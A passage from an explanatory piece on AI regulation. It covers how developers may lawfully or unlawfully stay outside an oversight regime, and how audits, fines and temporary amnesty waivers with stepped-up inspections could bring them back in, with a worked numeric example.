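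Some of the alternatives also need enforcement to work. Random audits don't deter anyone unless they can lead to a fine, and a promise of leniency gives little incentive to a developer who expects never to be caught. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be especially severe for the most capable models, which also carry the most risk. They think outside auditors and government mandates would reduce the problem but not solve it.

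Inspectors can't penalise a developer who leaves the process lawfully, and keeping a model internal or buying from another country may break no rule. Legislators can close some of these gaps, for instance with rules that count split projects as one. Where they can't, lighter requirements may be the only way to keep developers in the process.

To reduce unlawful avoidance, a regulator could waive fines for developers who come forward within six months and then increase inspections. If the staffing agency expected the chance of detection to rise from 10% to 30%, its expected loss from staying outside would be 3.5 units. That is more than the strict tier's net burden of 3, so the agency would come forward while the waiver lasted. The regulator would have to offer such waivers rarely, since developers who expected another one could stay outside until then.
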